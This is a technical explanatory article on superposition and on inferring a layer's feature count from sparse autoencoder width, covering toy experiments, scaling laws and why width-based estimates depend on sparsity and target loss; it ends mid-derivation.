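# Inferring how many features a neural network layer stores from the width of sparse autoencoders

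## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a neural network turns the network's input into a list of numbers, called an activation vector. Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, think of an activation vector as a mixture of simpler properties of the input, called features. They suspect that a layer can store more features than its activation vector has numbers, an idea known as the superposition hypothesis. One proposed way to estimate how many features a layer stores uses sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split activation vectors into parts. It infers the number of features from how large the autoencoder has to be.

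### Activation vectors and features

Let d be the dimension of a layer, meaning the number of coordinates in its activation vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) studied a very small language model with a layer of d = 512 neurons. Each token of text (a word or a piece of one) gives 512 numbers, or one point in a 512-dimensional space.

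Reading such a vector neuron by neuron works badly. One of the 512 neurons, for example, responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons like this polysemantic.

Reading directions instead of single neurons may work better. A feature, in this usage, is a property of the input that the layer represents, in the simplest account along one direction of activation space. "This text is in Arabic script" could be one. If the layer stores M features with directions g₁ to g_M, the activation vector x is roughly a weighted sum of them:

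x ≈ Σⱼ aⱼ gⱼ, with j running from 1 to M,

where aⱼ is the strength of feature j on this input, and zero when the feature is absent. Only the step from features to activations is linear here. Deciding whether a text is sarcastic can take any amount of non-linear computation, and the result can still sit along a straight line. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen".

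Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the source of most of the current vocabulary, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and tentatively favored one in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. This definition makes features hard to count, because their number, M, then depends on a larger network that nobody has trained.

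### Superposition, with five arrows in a plane

A space of d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer stores M features and M is greater than d, some of the feature directions must overlap. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition.

With d = 2 and M = 5, the five features can be represented by arrows of length 1 in a plane, 72° apart like the corners of a regular pentagon. Projecting the activation vector onto a feature's arrow gives a reading for that feature. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its own reading is 1. The two neighboring features read 0.31, the cosine of 72°, and the two on the far side read −0.81. Those four readings should be zero, and the errors are called interference. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then replacing negative values with zero (the ReLU function, a standard component of neural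 networks) removes the interference. Feature 1 now reads 0.69, which is somewhat too low, and the other four read zero. Two dimensions therefore hold five features, so the number of features per dimension, M/d, is 2.5.

The procedure fails when features are active at the same time. Suppose feature 1 is absent and its two neighbors are each active at strength 1. Their sum points exactly along arrow 1, with length 0.62, so the procedure reports feature 1 at 0.31 and both neighbors at zero. If all five features are active at equal strength, they cancel, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an input with no active features.

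Whether sharing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features coincide. If each of the five is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 0.1% of inputs. At 30% each, they coincide on 47%. Elhage and colleagues saw this trade-off in small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were sparse, it stored more than two and let them overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists pentagons among the shapes that such networks learn. It also gives a lower bound on interference. For M arrows of length 1 in d dimensions, the squared overlaps, with each pair counted twice, add up to at least M(M − d)/d. For five arrows in a plane the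 bound is 7.5, and the regular pentagon attains it.

Even in toy models, where every feature is known in advance, "features per dimension" can mean two things. Shi and colleagues distinguish the ratio M/d from the packing degree, the number of features per dimension that a given kind of decoder can recover to a given accuracy. In their example, two features point in opposite directions along a single line. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly when they are rarely active, losing about 1% of each feature's variance if each is active 1% of the time. The best purely linear decoder loses half of the variance, however rare the features are. So at any strict tolerance, the packing degree is 2 for the ReLU decoder and 0 for the linear one, even though the features are the same.

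A layer's dimension d does not usefully limit the number of features M it can store. If directions need only be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Recovering the individual directions from their sum is harder, but no formula gives the number of features in a layer of 512 neurons, so researchers have to estimate it empirically.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition on their own. If two features are stored at right angles to each other but rotated 45° from the neurons, each neuron responds to both features even though the features do not overlap. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image classifier in which many of the best-known polysemantic neurons were found. It attributes the polysemanticity to an architecture that overloaded the late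 layers and to weak tools for inspecting them. After ordinary architectural improvements, with model size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata offers this account as a working hypothesis and extends it to language models. If it holds there, M/d may be much closer to 1 than superposition would suggest.

### The sparse autoencoder

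If activation vectors are sparse sums of unknown directions, it should be possible to recover the directions from a large enough sample of vectors. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) aim to learn a set of directions that contains a close match for every direction the network uses. The learned directions need not all match something in the network, so a set much larger than M could also meet this goal.

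A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer, trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active hidden units. Each hidden unit is a latent. Their number, n, is the dictionary width, and the experimenter chooses it. The encoder turns an activation vector x into n latent activations z, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Wz + b

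Here E is a matrix with n rows and d columns, W has d rows and n columns, and b and c are learned offsets. Each column of W is the decoder direction of one latent, a vector of length 1 in activation space, and the n columns form the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ has the same form as the sum of features above, with latents in place of features. The method assumes that latents correspond to features.

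Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations times a constant λ:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

Without the penalty, the autoencoder can copy x exactly once n reaches 2d, by using one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and another for the negative part, but we learn nothing about x from this copy. The penalty raises the loss for each active latent, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct each input from few of them. The decoder directions have fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening the matching column of W.

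The L1 penalty biases every active latent towards zero. If a single latent should have activation a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest when its learned activation z is a − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 a true activation of 1 comes out as 0.9. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest latent activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder is trained on reconstruction error alone, and the experimenter sets the sparsity directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it.

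Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms for finding sparse decompositions before settling on the autoencoder. They chose it partly because it can handle very large datasets (theirs had 8 billion activation vectors) and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features the network itself cannot access. An autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as a layer of the network. Which features count as "stored" again depends on the method used to read them.

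One latent in a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 4,096 tracked Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Its decoder direction put sizable weight on 27 neurons, and no single neuron tracked Arabic script in the same way.

### Sparsity, error and dead latents

The sparsity level, k or L0, is the number of latents active on one input: an average for autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, and a fixed maximum for TopK. Reconstruction error needs a scale, because activation vectors differ in size from layer to layer. The usual fix, which Gao and colleagues adopt, is to divide by the error of always guessing the mean activation x̄. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained:

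FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

An error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an error of 1 is no better than guessing the mean. Lowering k makes the code sparser but raises the error, so an error figure means little without its k. As k approaches d, reconstruction becomes trivial again.

A small reconstruction error can still affect the information the network relies on most, so researchers also measure downstream loss, the damage to the network's predictions when the reconstruction x̂ replaces x. How good the result looks depends heavily on the baseline. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Measured against a baseline that sets the layer to zero, its reconstructions recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 running on them predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

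A dead latent never, or almost never, activates on the data; Gao and colleagues apply the label after 10 million tokens without an activation. Up to 90% of their latents were dead when they took no countermeasures. With changes to the starting weights and the loss, only 7% were dead in the 16-million-latent run. An earlier autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained at Anthropic had 34 million latents, of which 12 million were alive. The nominal width n can therefore be almost three times the number of directions the autoencoder uses.

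Counting only live latents doesn't fully solve this. Bricken and colleagues found a group of latents that activated on roughly one token in ten million. Almost none were interpretable, and the group looked like an artifact of training. Neel Nanda, who independently replicated the work on a similar model, found no dead latents, but more than half of the latents fell into an ultra-rare group. On one input, 95% of that group activated together.

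### Expansion factor and features per dimension

The ratio n/d, called the expansion factor, is a setting the researcher chooses, though it is easy to confuse with M/d, the quantity of interest. Cunningham and colleagues write the size of the hidden layer as R times the input dimension and list R among the hyperparameters, the values a researcher picks before training. An autoencoder with R = 2 has twice as many latents as the layer has dimensions because the researcher chose that ratio.

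The most quoted range in this literature, 1 to 256 times d, is the range of dictionary widths that Bricken and colleagues tried. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a 512-neuron layer, and did most of their detailed analysis at 4,096 latents, 8 times d, because that size was convenient to study. The experiment did not show that the layer stores 8 or 256 features per neuron, and new and rarer features were still appearing in the widest dictionaries. Wider dictionaries also tend to replace one latent with several more specific ones (feature splitting), which makes it even harder to equate latents with features.

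A figure for features per dimension is meaningful only if the layer is specified. The 4,096 latents are an 8-fold expansion of that model's 512 neurons, but those neurons take their input from the residual stream, a vector of only 128 dimensions that carries information between the model's components. Relative to the residual stream, the same latents would be a 32-fold expansion.

### Why anyone wants the count

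One reason to estimate the number of features M is curiosity about how networks store information. If M is close to the layer's dimension d, the layer could in principle give each feature its own perpendicular direction. If M/d is 100, nearly every feature would overlap with others, and interference would be constant.

The more practical reason is that nobody can judge how complete a dictionary is without some idea of M. Bricken and colleagues hoped to use features to monitor a network, for instance by watching for one that matters to safety. Seeing a feature activate is informative whatever else the dictionary contains, but concluding that a network has no feature for deceiving its users requires a dictionary with few gaps.

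A larger M also makes the autoencoder more expensive to train and check. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, Bricken and colleagues considered a dictionary 100 times as wide. Each of its million latents would have 10,000 encoder weights and 10,000 decoder weights, for a total of about 20 billion parameters to study one layer. Since many features are probably rare, the autoencoder might also have to train on a substantial part of the original model's training text, and could need more compute than the original model did. Checking the results would add to the expense. They estimated that having a large language model simulate 100,000 features on a single 4,096-token passage would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices. They did not know whether the right expansion factor stays constant as models grow, and they allowed that the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed notion.

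Large laboratories have since become less committed to a full catalogue of features. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from the long-term aim of fully explaining networks towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

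## The argument from dictionary width to a feature count

Researchers cannot observe M directly, but they choose the dictionary width n and can measure the loss at each width. The proposal is to train wider and wider dictionaries on the same layer until extra width stops helping, and to take that width as the feature count. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each activation vector of the layer is a sparse sum of features from a fixed set of M.
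2. A good dictionary gives each feature exactly one latent.
3. The loss stops falling once every feature has its latent.
4. So the width at which the loss stops falling is M.

Premise 1 requires a complete list of the meaningful directions in activation space, with a definite length, which is a stronger claim than that some directions are meaningful. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) still uses premise 2. It measures superposition with autoencoders on the reasoning that, if networks really use superposition, autoencoders should recover the underlying features. Premise 3 connects the features, which nobody can count, to the measurable loss. Bricken and colleagues hoped for something like premise 3 when they chose to study a one-layer model, since a small model probably has fewer "true features" and small dictionaries might cover them all. Real loss curves flatten gradually, so in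 practice a researcher picks a target loss and looks for the width that reaches it.

### Upper bound, lower bound or estimate

Suppose the loss levels off at 10,000 latents. A researcher could conclude that M is at most, at least, or about 10,000. These conclusions rest on different parts of premise 2, which claims both that every feature has a latent to itself and that no feature has more than one latent and every latent represents a feature.

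The upper bound requires every feature to have its own latent. If 10,000 latents cover all the features without sharing, M cannot exceed 10,000. The bound fails if one latent serves two features, or if the dictionary leaves out features that are too rare or too weak to affect the loss. Duplicate latents, such as three for Arabic script, don't invalidate the bound because they only raise the count.

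Two features can share a latent even with unlimited data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. An L1 penalty favors merging them. For example, if two perpendicular features are always active together at strength 1, two latents rebuild their sum with a total activation of 2, while one latent pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activation of 1.41, and so a smaller penalty.

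The lower bound depends on each latent representing a different feature. If that holds and the loss is still falling at 10,000 latents, the newest latents must represent new features, so M is at least 10,000. But an extra latent can also lower the loss by splitting an old feature into finer pieces or by fitting noise, in which case the lower bound fails. Features that the autoencoder misses don't affect the lower bound.

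Estimating the feature count from dictionary width requires that the dictionary has exactly one latent for each feature. A dictionary that misses 3,000 features and splits others into 3,000 extra latents would give the right count by luck, and the loss would not show the errors.

### Why the sparsity level has to be fixed

None of the premises includes k, the number of latents that may be active on one input. But the answer depends so heavily on k that the width has nothing to do with M when k is at either extreme.

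With no limit on k, the dictionary can be the exact copy from the previous section. It has 2d latents, a positive and a negative one for each coordinate, and rebuilds every activation vector with at most d of them active. For instance, the vector (3, −2) activates the first coordinate's positive latent at 3 and the second coordinate's negative latent at 2. The loss therefore reaches zero at n = 2d or earlier and cannot improve further. Taking that width as the feature count would give at most two features per dimension for every layer, whether M is half of d or a million times d. Bricken and colleagues' 512 neurons had ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so 512 latents, one per neuron, would be enough. The argument would then give one feature per dimension, even though those neurons visibly mix unrelated topics.

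With k = 1, a single latent has to match the whole activation vector, so the dictionary needs one latent for every distinct direction in the data. This can exceed the number of features, as the five arrows in a plane from the previous section show. If each feature is either absent or active at strength 1, and one or two are active at a time, there are 15 possible combinations. Two neighboring arrows add up to a vector halfway between them, which gives five new directions. Two arrows that are not neighbors add up to a vector along the existing arrow between them. A dictionary with k = 1 therefore needs 10 latents to rebuild data that five features generated. If the strengths can vary, neighboring pairs fill every angle between their arrows, and the required width grows with the number of data points. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty can have a similar problem. According to *How Optimality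 Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), when width is unlimited, one of the optimal solutions has a latent for each data point, or for each ray of data points lying in the same direction.

So for the same five features, the required width is at most 4 without a limit on k and 10 at k = 1. A plane has no sparsity levels between these extremes, but a layer with hundreds of dimensions has many, and the width needed for a given loss never increases as k rises. For that width to equal M, k would have to be close to s, the number of features actually active on an input. A single curve of loss against width therefore has two unknowns, M and s.

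Bricken and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they looked for a single number to identify the best dictionary. They tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data together. But runs with low reconstruction error and hundreds of active latents, in a layer with only 512 dimensions, could score better than sparser runs, and the score did not generally correlate with how interpretable the latents were. They used several signals instead, including inspecting the latents by hand.

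### The first estimates, 2022 and 2023

In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at the AI safety company Conjecture made an early attempt to count features this way in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

They started with toy data, where they knew the answer. They drew M = 512 random directions in a space of d = 256 dimensions and made each data vector by adding up about five of them at random strengths. Some features were more common than others, and some pairs tended to occur together. They then trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty and checked whether the decoder directions matched the 512 directions they had planted. Their score was the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true feature gⱼ, it takes the decoder direction wᵢ that points most nearly the same way, and it averages the results:

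MMCS = (1/M) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(wᵢ, gⱼ)

A perfect match scores 1. A dictionary of 512 random directions would score about 0.2.

The autoencoders recovered nearly all of the features, which slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought a dictionary might reconstruct the data well with the wrong directions. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the result in 2023 and mentions further replications by Trenton Bricken and Adam Shai. The L1 penalty had to be between roughly 0.03 and 0.3 in their units. Below that range, the autoencoders reconstructed the data well but learned the wrong directions, much as in the example with 2d latents.

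Width mattered much less. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as features recovered almost all the features. This helps with finding features but makes counting them difficult, because a recovery score that barely changes between 512 and 4,096 latents does not identify 512 as the true number. On a real network, the score cannot be computed at all, since nobody knows the true directions. The researchers therefore proposed three signals that don't require knowing them.

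The simplest indicator was dead latents. In the toy data, latents almost never died when the dictionary was no wider than the true feature count, M. Some died when it was wider or the sparsity penalty was too strong. By this test, a dictionary without dead latents would be no wider than M.

The reconstruction loss was a second signal. As the sparsity penalty rose, the loss stayed almost flat over a range and then jumped. The flat range overlapped with the settings that recovered the features. When the dictionary was too small, there was no flat range, because any sparsity damaged the reconstruction.

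The last signal was agreement between dictionaries of different widths, which they measured by putting the smaller dictionary in place of the true features in the MMCS formula. The reasoning was that two dictionaries that have both found the true features must agree, while two that have missed them will probably differ. However, if autoencoders learn the most common features first, a dictionary that is much too small will still agree with a larger one, because both contain those features. There is a hint of this in the toy results, where agreement seems to have been highest for a dictionary with half as many latents as there were features.

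Then they turned to a real model, a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The signals no longer agreed with one another:

- No latents died, even in the widest dictionaries, which pointed to more than 100,000 features, or about 400 per dimension of the residual stream.
- The loss dropped sharply at around 1,000 latents and flattened at around 32,000, without a clear optimum.
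- Dictionaries of different widths had often learned quite different directions, so their agreement gave no estimate.

The lower bound of 100,000 features depends on every live latent representing a separate feature. The Conjecture report itself listed other explanations, including noise in the activations. A latent that fits noise stays alive without representing a feature.

In a later review of the project, Sharkey regretted publishing the number, because many people had read too much into it despite the caveats, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders were undertrained. Sharkey also regretted a mistake in the penalty, which Logan Smith, as far as Sharkey could recall, had spotted while working on Cunningham and colleagues' paper. The team had divided the penalty by the number of latents, so at any given coefficient, doubling the width halved the penalty on each active latent. This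 may partly explain why no latents died in the widest dictionaries.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, in *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides from 2023, tried again at a smaller scale. The toy data now had 512 features in 64 dimensions, eight per dimension instead of two. The language model had a residual stream of only 16 dimensions, and they trained sparse autoencoders on a 64-dimensional layer inside the model. They dropped the loss signal. This time the plots for the real layer looked much more like those for the toy data, and they very tentatively put the layer's feature count between 512 and 1,024. That would be 8 to 16 features per dimension of the layer, or 32 to 64 per dimension of the residual stream, which is the basis of the earlier figure of about 400. By labelling a subset of the latents by hand, they estimated that about 600 were easy to label.

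The slides include labels for a random sample of 31 latents, which show that latents corresponded only loosely to features. One latent responded to a full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", which looks like a single feature. Sharkey and colleagues marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, including one that responded both to equations and to fragments of words about the brain. Polysemantic latents make the count too low. Three latents had to do with scores or upvotes and may be one feature counted three times, and another may have been dead. Duplicate and dead latents make the count too high. Because there are errors in both directions, the range of 512 to 1,024 is only a rough estimate, not an upper or lower bound.

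### Harder tests with known features

Premise 2 often failed in later toy experiments that put more features into each dimension. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted M = 3,200 features in d = 100 dimensions, with about 20 active on each input. They matched the autoencoders to this data, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents. Premise 1 was true by construction.

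In the simplest version, where every feature was equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained 67 to 73% of the variance, which researchers might well accept on a real model, but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When the features varied in frequency, as they probably do in real networks, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%. A dictionary can have exactly the right width and sparsity and reconstruct most of the data, yet contain few of the features.

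Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap between reconstruction and learning on real language models. Dictionaries whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for ordinary dictionaries. This restriction still leaves room for learning, because up to 36% of a direction's squared length can lie outside its starting direction. Even so, it is hard to infer a feature count from a loss that mostly random directions can nearly match.

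By contrast, a training method called GBA recovers nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025). Both experiments had 32 features per dimension, but this one had only three features active at a time, instead of about 20. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that autoencoders generally fail to achieve full recovery unless the features are extremely sparse. Full recovery there means that the dictionary with the lowest loss consists of the true features, in any order, with all surplus latents at zero, which is what a count by width needs. So whether premise 2 holds depends on s and on the training method, and nobody knows s for a real layer.

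### Five counts that are easy to confuse

In theory, a layer can hold far more features than it has dimensions. This seems to support large feature counts, which is part of the argument's appeal, but the theoretical results concern several different quantities, none of which is the number of features a trained layer stores.

| Count | What it counts | What sets or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Representable features | Directions that fit into d dimensions with small overlaps | Geometry and the tolerated overlap |
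| Jointly readable features | Features whose strengths one decoder can recover while s of them are active | d, s, the kind of decoder and the tolerated error |
| Computable features | New features that a network with d neurons can work out from its inputs | The network's parameters, precision and depth |
| Stored features (M) | Features that the trained layer does represent | Training data, objective and architecture |
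| Dictionary width (n) | Latents in the autoencoder | The experimenter |

**Representable features.** Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, calculated this count for Llama 2 7B, an open language model with d = 4,096. The result depends on how much overlap between directions the model tolerates, which Guha estimated from the model's word embeddings as a cosine similarity of 0.0645. At this tolerance, a formula fitted to simulations of random directions allows only about 277 directions, fewer than the 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. A formula fitted to directions that an optimizer has pushed apart allows about 40 million.

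The 40 million is an extrapolation, because the fitted sets contained at most 32,000 directions. Guha's simpler formula, fitted to the same data, would give about 2 billion. The tolerance has an even larger effect, since raising it from 0.05 to 0.09 for a layer of 8,192 dimensions increases the capacity from 240 million to 200 trillion. Guha considers the absolute values unreliable and stresses that they describe what is geometrically possible, not what a model uses.

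Feature directions are useful only if they can be read while others are active. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish two requirements that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature's strength, to within an error ε, on every input with at most s active features.

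If the decoder may be non-linear, a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, applies. A layer can store M features so that the decoder recovers them exactly if d is of the order of

s · log(M/s).

The decoder works by searching through all the combinations of features that would produce the activation vector and choosing the one with the smallest total strength. If each feature needs a linear readout instead, Garg and colleagues prove that d of the order of s² · log M is enough, and that d must be at least of the order of

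(s²/log s) · log(M/s).

The number of dimensions needed therefore grows nearly quadratically with the number of features active at once for a linear readout, but only linearly for the search. The lower bound still holds for on/off features when the readout has an offset and an activation function, as a sparse autoencoder's encoder does. An autoencoder might then fail to read features that a stronger decoder could recover from the same layer.

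To prove that s² · log M dimensions are enough, suppose each feature has a random direction of length 1 and no two directions overlap by more than μ. Reading one feature while s features are active picks up interference of at most sμ, so setting μ = ε/s keeps the error within ε. Random directions in d dimensions can meet this limit as long as M is below about e^(dμ²/4). For d = 4,096 and an error of one half, the threshold for telling whether an on/off feature is present, the formula guarantees room for about 2 trillion features if three are active at once, 28,000 if five are active, and only 13 if ten are active. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, since 4,096 perpendicular directions would hold 4,096 features however many were active. But they show how much a capacity estimate can depend on s.

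The same dependence may help explain the toy experiments. Ignoring the unknown constant, s · log(M/s) is about 22 for the data with three active features in 128 dimensions, and about 101 for Korznikov and colleagues' data in 100 dimensions, so their test was probably close to the limit of what any decoder could recover from each input.

Garg and colleagues also show that features can have almost identical directions and still be readable, provided that each readout is nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions. A researcher who matches features by cosine similarity, as MMCS does, could count two such features as one. Readable features can't have almost identical directions if the feature directions and the readouts all have lengths close to 1.

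**Computable features.** Storing a feature is easier than computing it. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that a network with d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features, for problems such as detecting which pairs of inputs are active together. For 512 neurons this is a few tens of thousands, up to an unknown constant, while Bricken and colleagues' widest dictionary had 131,072 latents. The theorem doesn't show that most of those latents can't be features. As Shi and colleagues explain, it applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in a large family, and a network that performs one particular task can need fewer resources. A layer can also store features that earlier layers computed.

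The argument is meant to estimate M, the number of stored features, and the other results place almost no constraint on it. Even limited numerical precision gives only a loose upper limit. Shi and colleagues note that if each coordinate can take only finitely many distinguishable values, the layer can carry only finitely many messages. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons with 256 distinguishable values each, or 4,096 bits in total, and 20 on/off features are active on each input. The number of bits needed to specify which 20 are active grows only with the logarithm of M, so the limit on M is above 10⁶².

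If theory capped M at, say, 2d, a researcher could stop widening the dictionary there and treat any further improvement in the loss as splitting or noise. But the ceiling grows exponentially in d, so it may be far above the width of any dictionary that is practical to train, in which case it can't rule out any of those widths as a feature count. The 2022 report described about 400 features per dimension as "a lot of superposition" but possible, given the exponential limit, and perhaps not even surprising, since the model's vocabulary was similar in size to the feature count.

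## The width needed for a given reconstruction loss

According to premise 3 of the width argument, the loss stops falling once every feature has its own latent. Nobody has reported this happening in a large language model. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary results, the loss fell consistently as researchers widened their dictionaries to a few million latents. Calculating the width needed for a target loss requires a formula for how loss falls with width.

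### The scaling law

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of many widths and sparsity levels on one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. They kept training each one until its loss had almost stopped improving. One formula described the final losses, measured as the fraction of variance unexplained:

L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−a(k)) + B(k)

B(k) is the floor, the part of the loss that does not depend on the width n. The rest is the reducible loss. A(k) sets its size, and the exponent a(k) sets how fast it shrinks, since each doubling of the width multiplies it by 2^(−a). All three quantities depend on the sparsity level k, and for the GPT-4 layer the fit gave

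A(k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k)

a(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

B(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

At k = 32, the exponent is 0.163 and the floor is 0.199. At k = 128, the exponent is 0.221 and the floor is 0.177. Extra width therefore reduces the loss faster when more latents may be active, but slowly in both cases. Halving the reducible loss takes 71 times as many latents at k = 32 and 23 times as many at k = 128.

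The law covers only small values of k, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the layer dimension d. On GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model with d = 768, the loss departed from the earlier trends at k = 512 and became much less sensitive to width.

An earlier form of the law, L = A · n^(−a), had no floor and is a straight line on log-log axes. Gao and colleagues at first saw no reason for a floor, since a dictionary of unlimited width can reconstruct any vector perfectly, even at k = 1. But adding one made the formula fit substantially better.

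Some researchers still use the simpler form, which has no floor. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied autoencoders with k = 16 to embeddings of scientific abstracts, and fitted the loss as 0.61 · n^(−0.12) for astronomy and 0.67 · n^(−0.13) for computer science. Under these fits, some finite width reaches any target loss above zero. A loss of 0.10 would take about 3.5 million latents for astronomy and 2.3 million for computer science.

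### From a target loss to a width

Solving the law for n gives the width that reaches a chosen loss L:

n = (A / (L − B))^(1/a)

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a curve of this kind to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google with d = 3,584:

L(n) = 0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

They used autoencoders from *Gemma Scope*, an open collection that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. For this layer, the collection has seven widths from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents, each double the previous one.

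For a target of 0.25, the reducible loss has to come down to 0.25 − 0.186 = 0.064. Dividing 2.708 by 0.064 gives 42.3, and raising that to the power 1/0.317 gives about 135,000 latents. The same calculation for other targets gives:

| Target loss | Width n | Expansion factor n/d | Compared with the trained widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 22,000 | 6 | Within the range |
| 0.25 | 135,000 | 38 | Within the range |
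| 0.20 | 16.3 million | 4,600 | 16 times the widest |
| 0.19 | 850 million | 237,000 | 810 times the widest |
| 0.186 | No finite width | None | The floor itself |

On the fitted curve, the narrowest autoencoder has a loss of 0.311 and the widest 0.219. The widths for losses of 0.30 and 0.25 are interpolated between trained autoencoders. The widths for 0.20 and 0.19 assume that the formula holds far beyond the widest one.

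The curve also describes only one sparsity level. In *Gemma Scope*, each latent switches on above its own learned threshold, so k is an average instead of a fixed maximum. Engels and colleagues chose the autoencoder closest to k = 60 at each width. The GPT-4 law gives an idea of how much the choice of k matters. For a loss of 0.30 on the GPT-4 layer, it gives about 16 million latents at k = 32 and about 410,000 at k = 128, so allowing four times as many active latents reduces the implied feature count by a factor of 38.

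Anthropic's results show the same trade-off at a fixed width. On the residual stream of a four-layer model, three dictionaries of 131,072 latents differed only in the strength of the L1 penalty. With the weakest penalty, about 82 latents were active on an average input and the loss was 0.095. With the strongest, about 9 were active and the loss was 0.255.

The test text also affects the result. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of every passage because early tokens are easier to reconstruct, while Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens. Losses of 0.25 in the two papers are therefore not equivalent.

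### Why the curve has no elbow

A power law plotted on ordinary axes seems to have an elbow, where a steep fall turns into a slow one. The position of the elbow depends on how far the plot extends, so the width there is not a good estimate of the feature count. On the Gemma curve, every doubling of the width removes 20% of the reducible loss, whether from 16,000 to 32,000 latents or from 500,000 to a million, so there is no width at which the fractional gain drops.

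The target loss therefore determines the feature count. On the Gemma curve, a loss of 0.283 implies ten features per dimension, and a loss of 0.209 implies a thousand. These targets differ by about 7% of the variance, and the curve gives no reason to choose one over the other.

A researcher who chooses the target by its effect on the language model's predictions still has to decide how much damage to accept. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed sparsity level, downstream loss follows a clean power law in reconstruction error, so a smooth curve in one measure is also smooth in the other.

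A smooth curve does not show that the number of features is unlimited, either. Suppose that premises 1 and 2 hold, that a dictionary of n latents contains the n features that account for the most variance, and that the contribution of the j-th feature is proportional to j^(−(1+a)). The variance the dictionary misses is the sum of the contributions from feature n + 1 to feature M, which is approximately proportional to

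n^(−a) − M^(−a)

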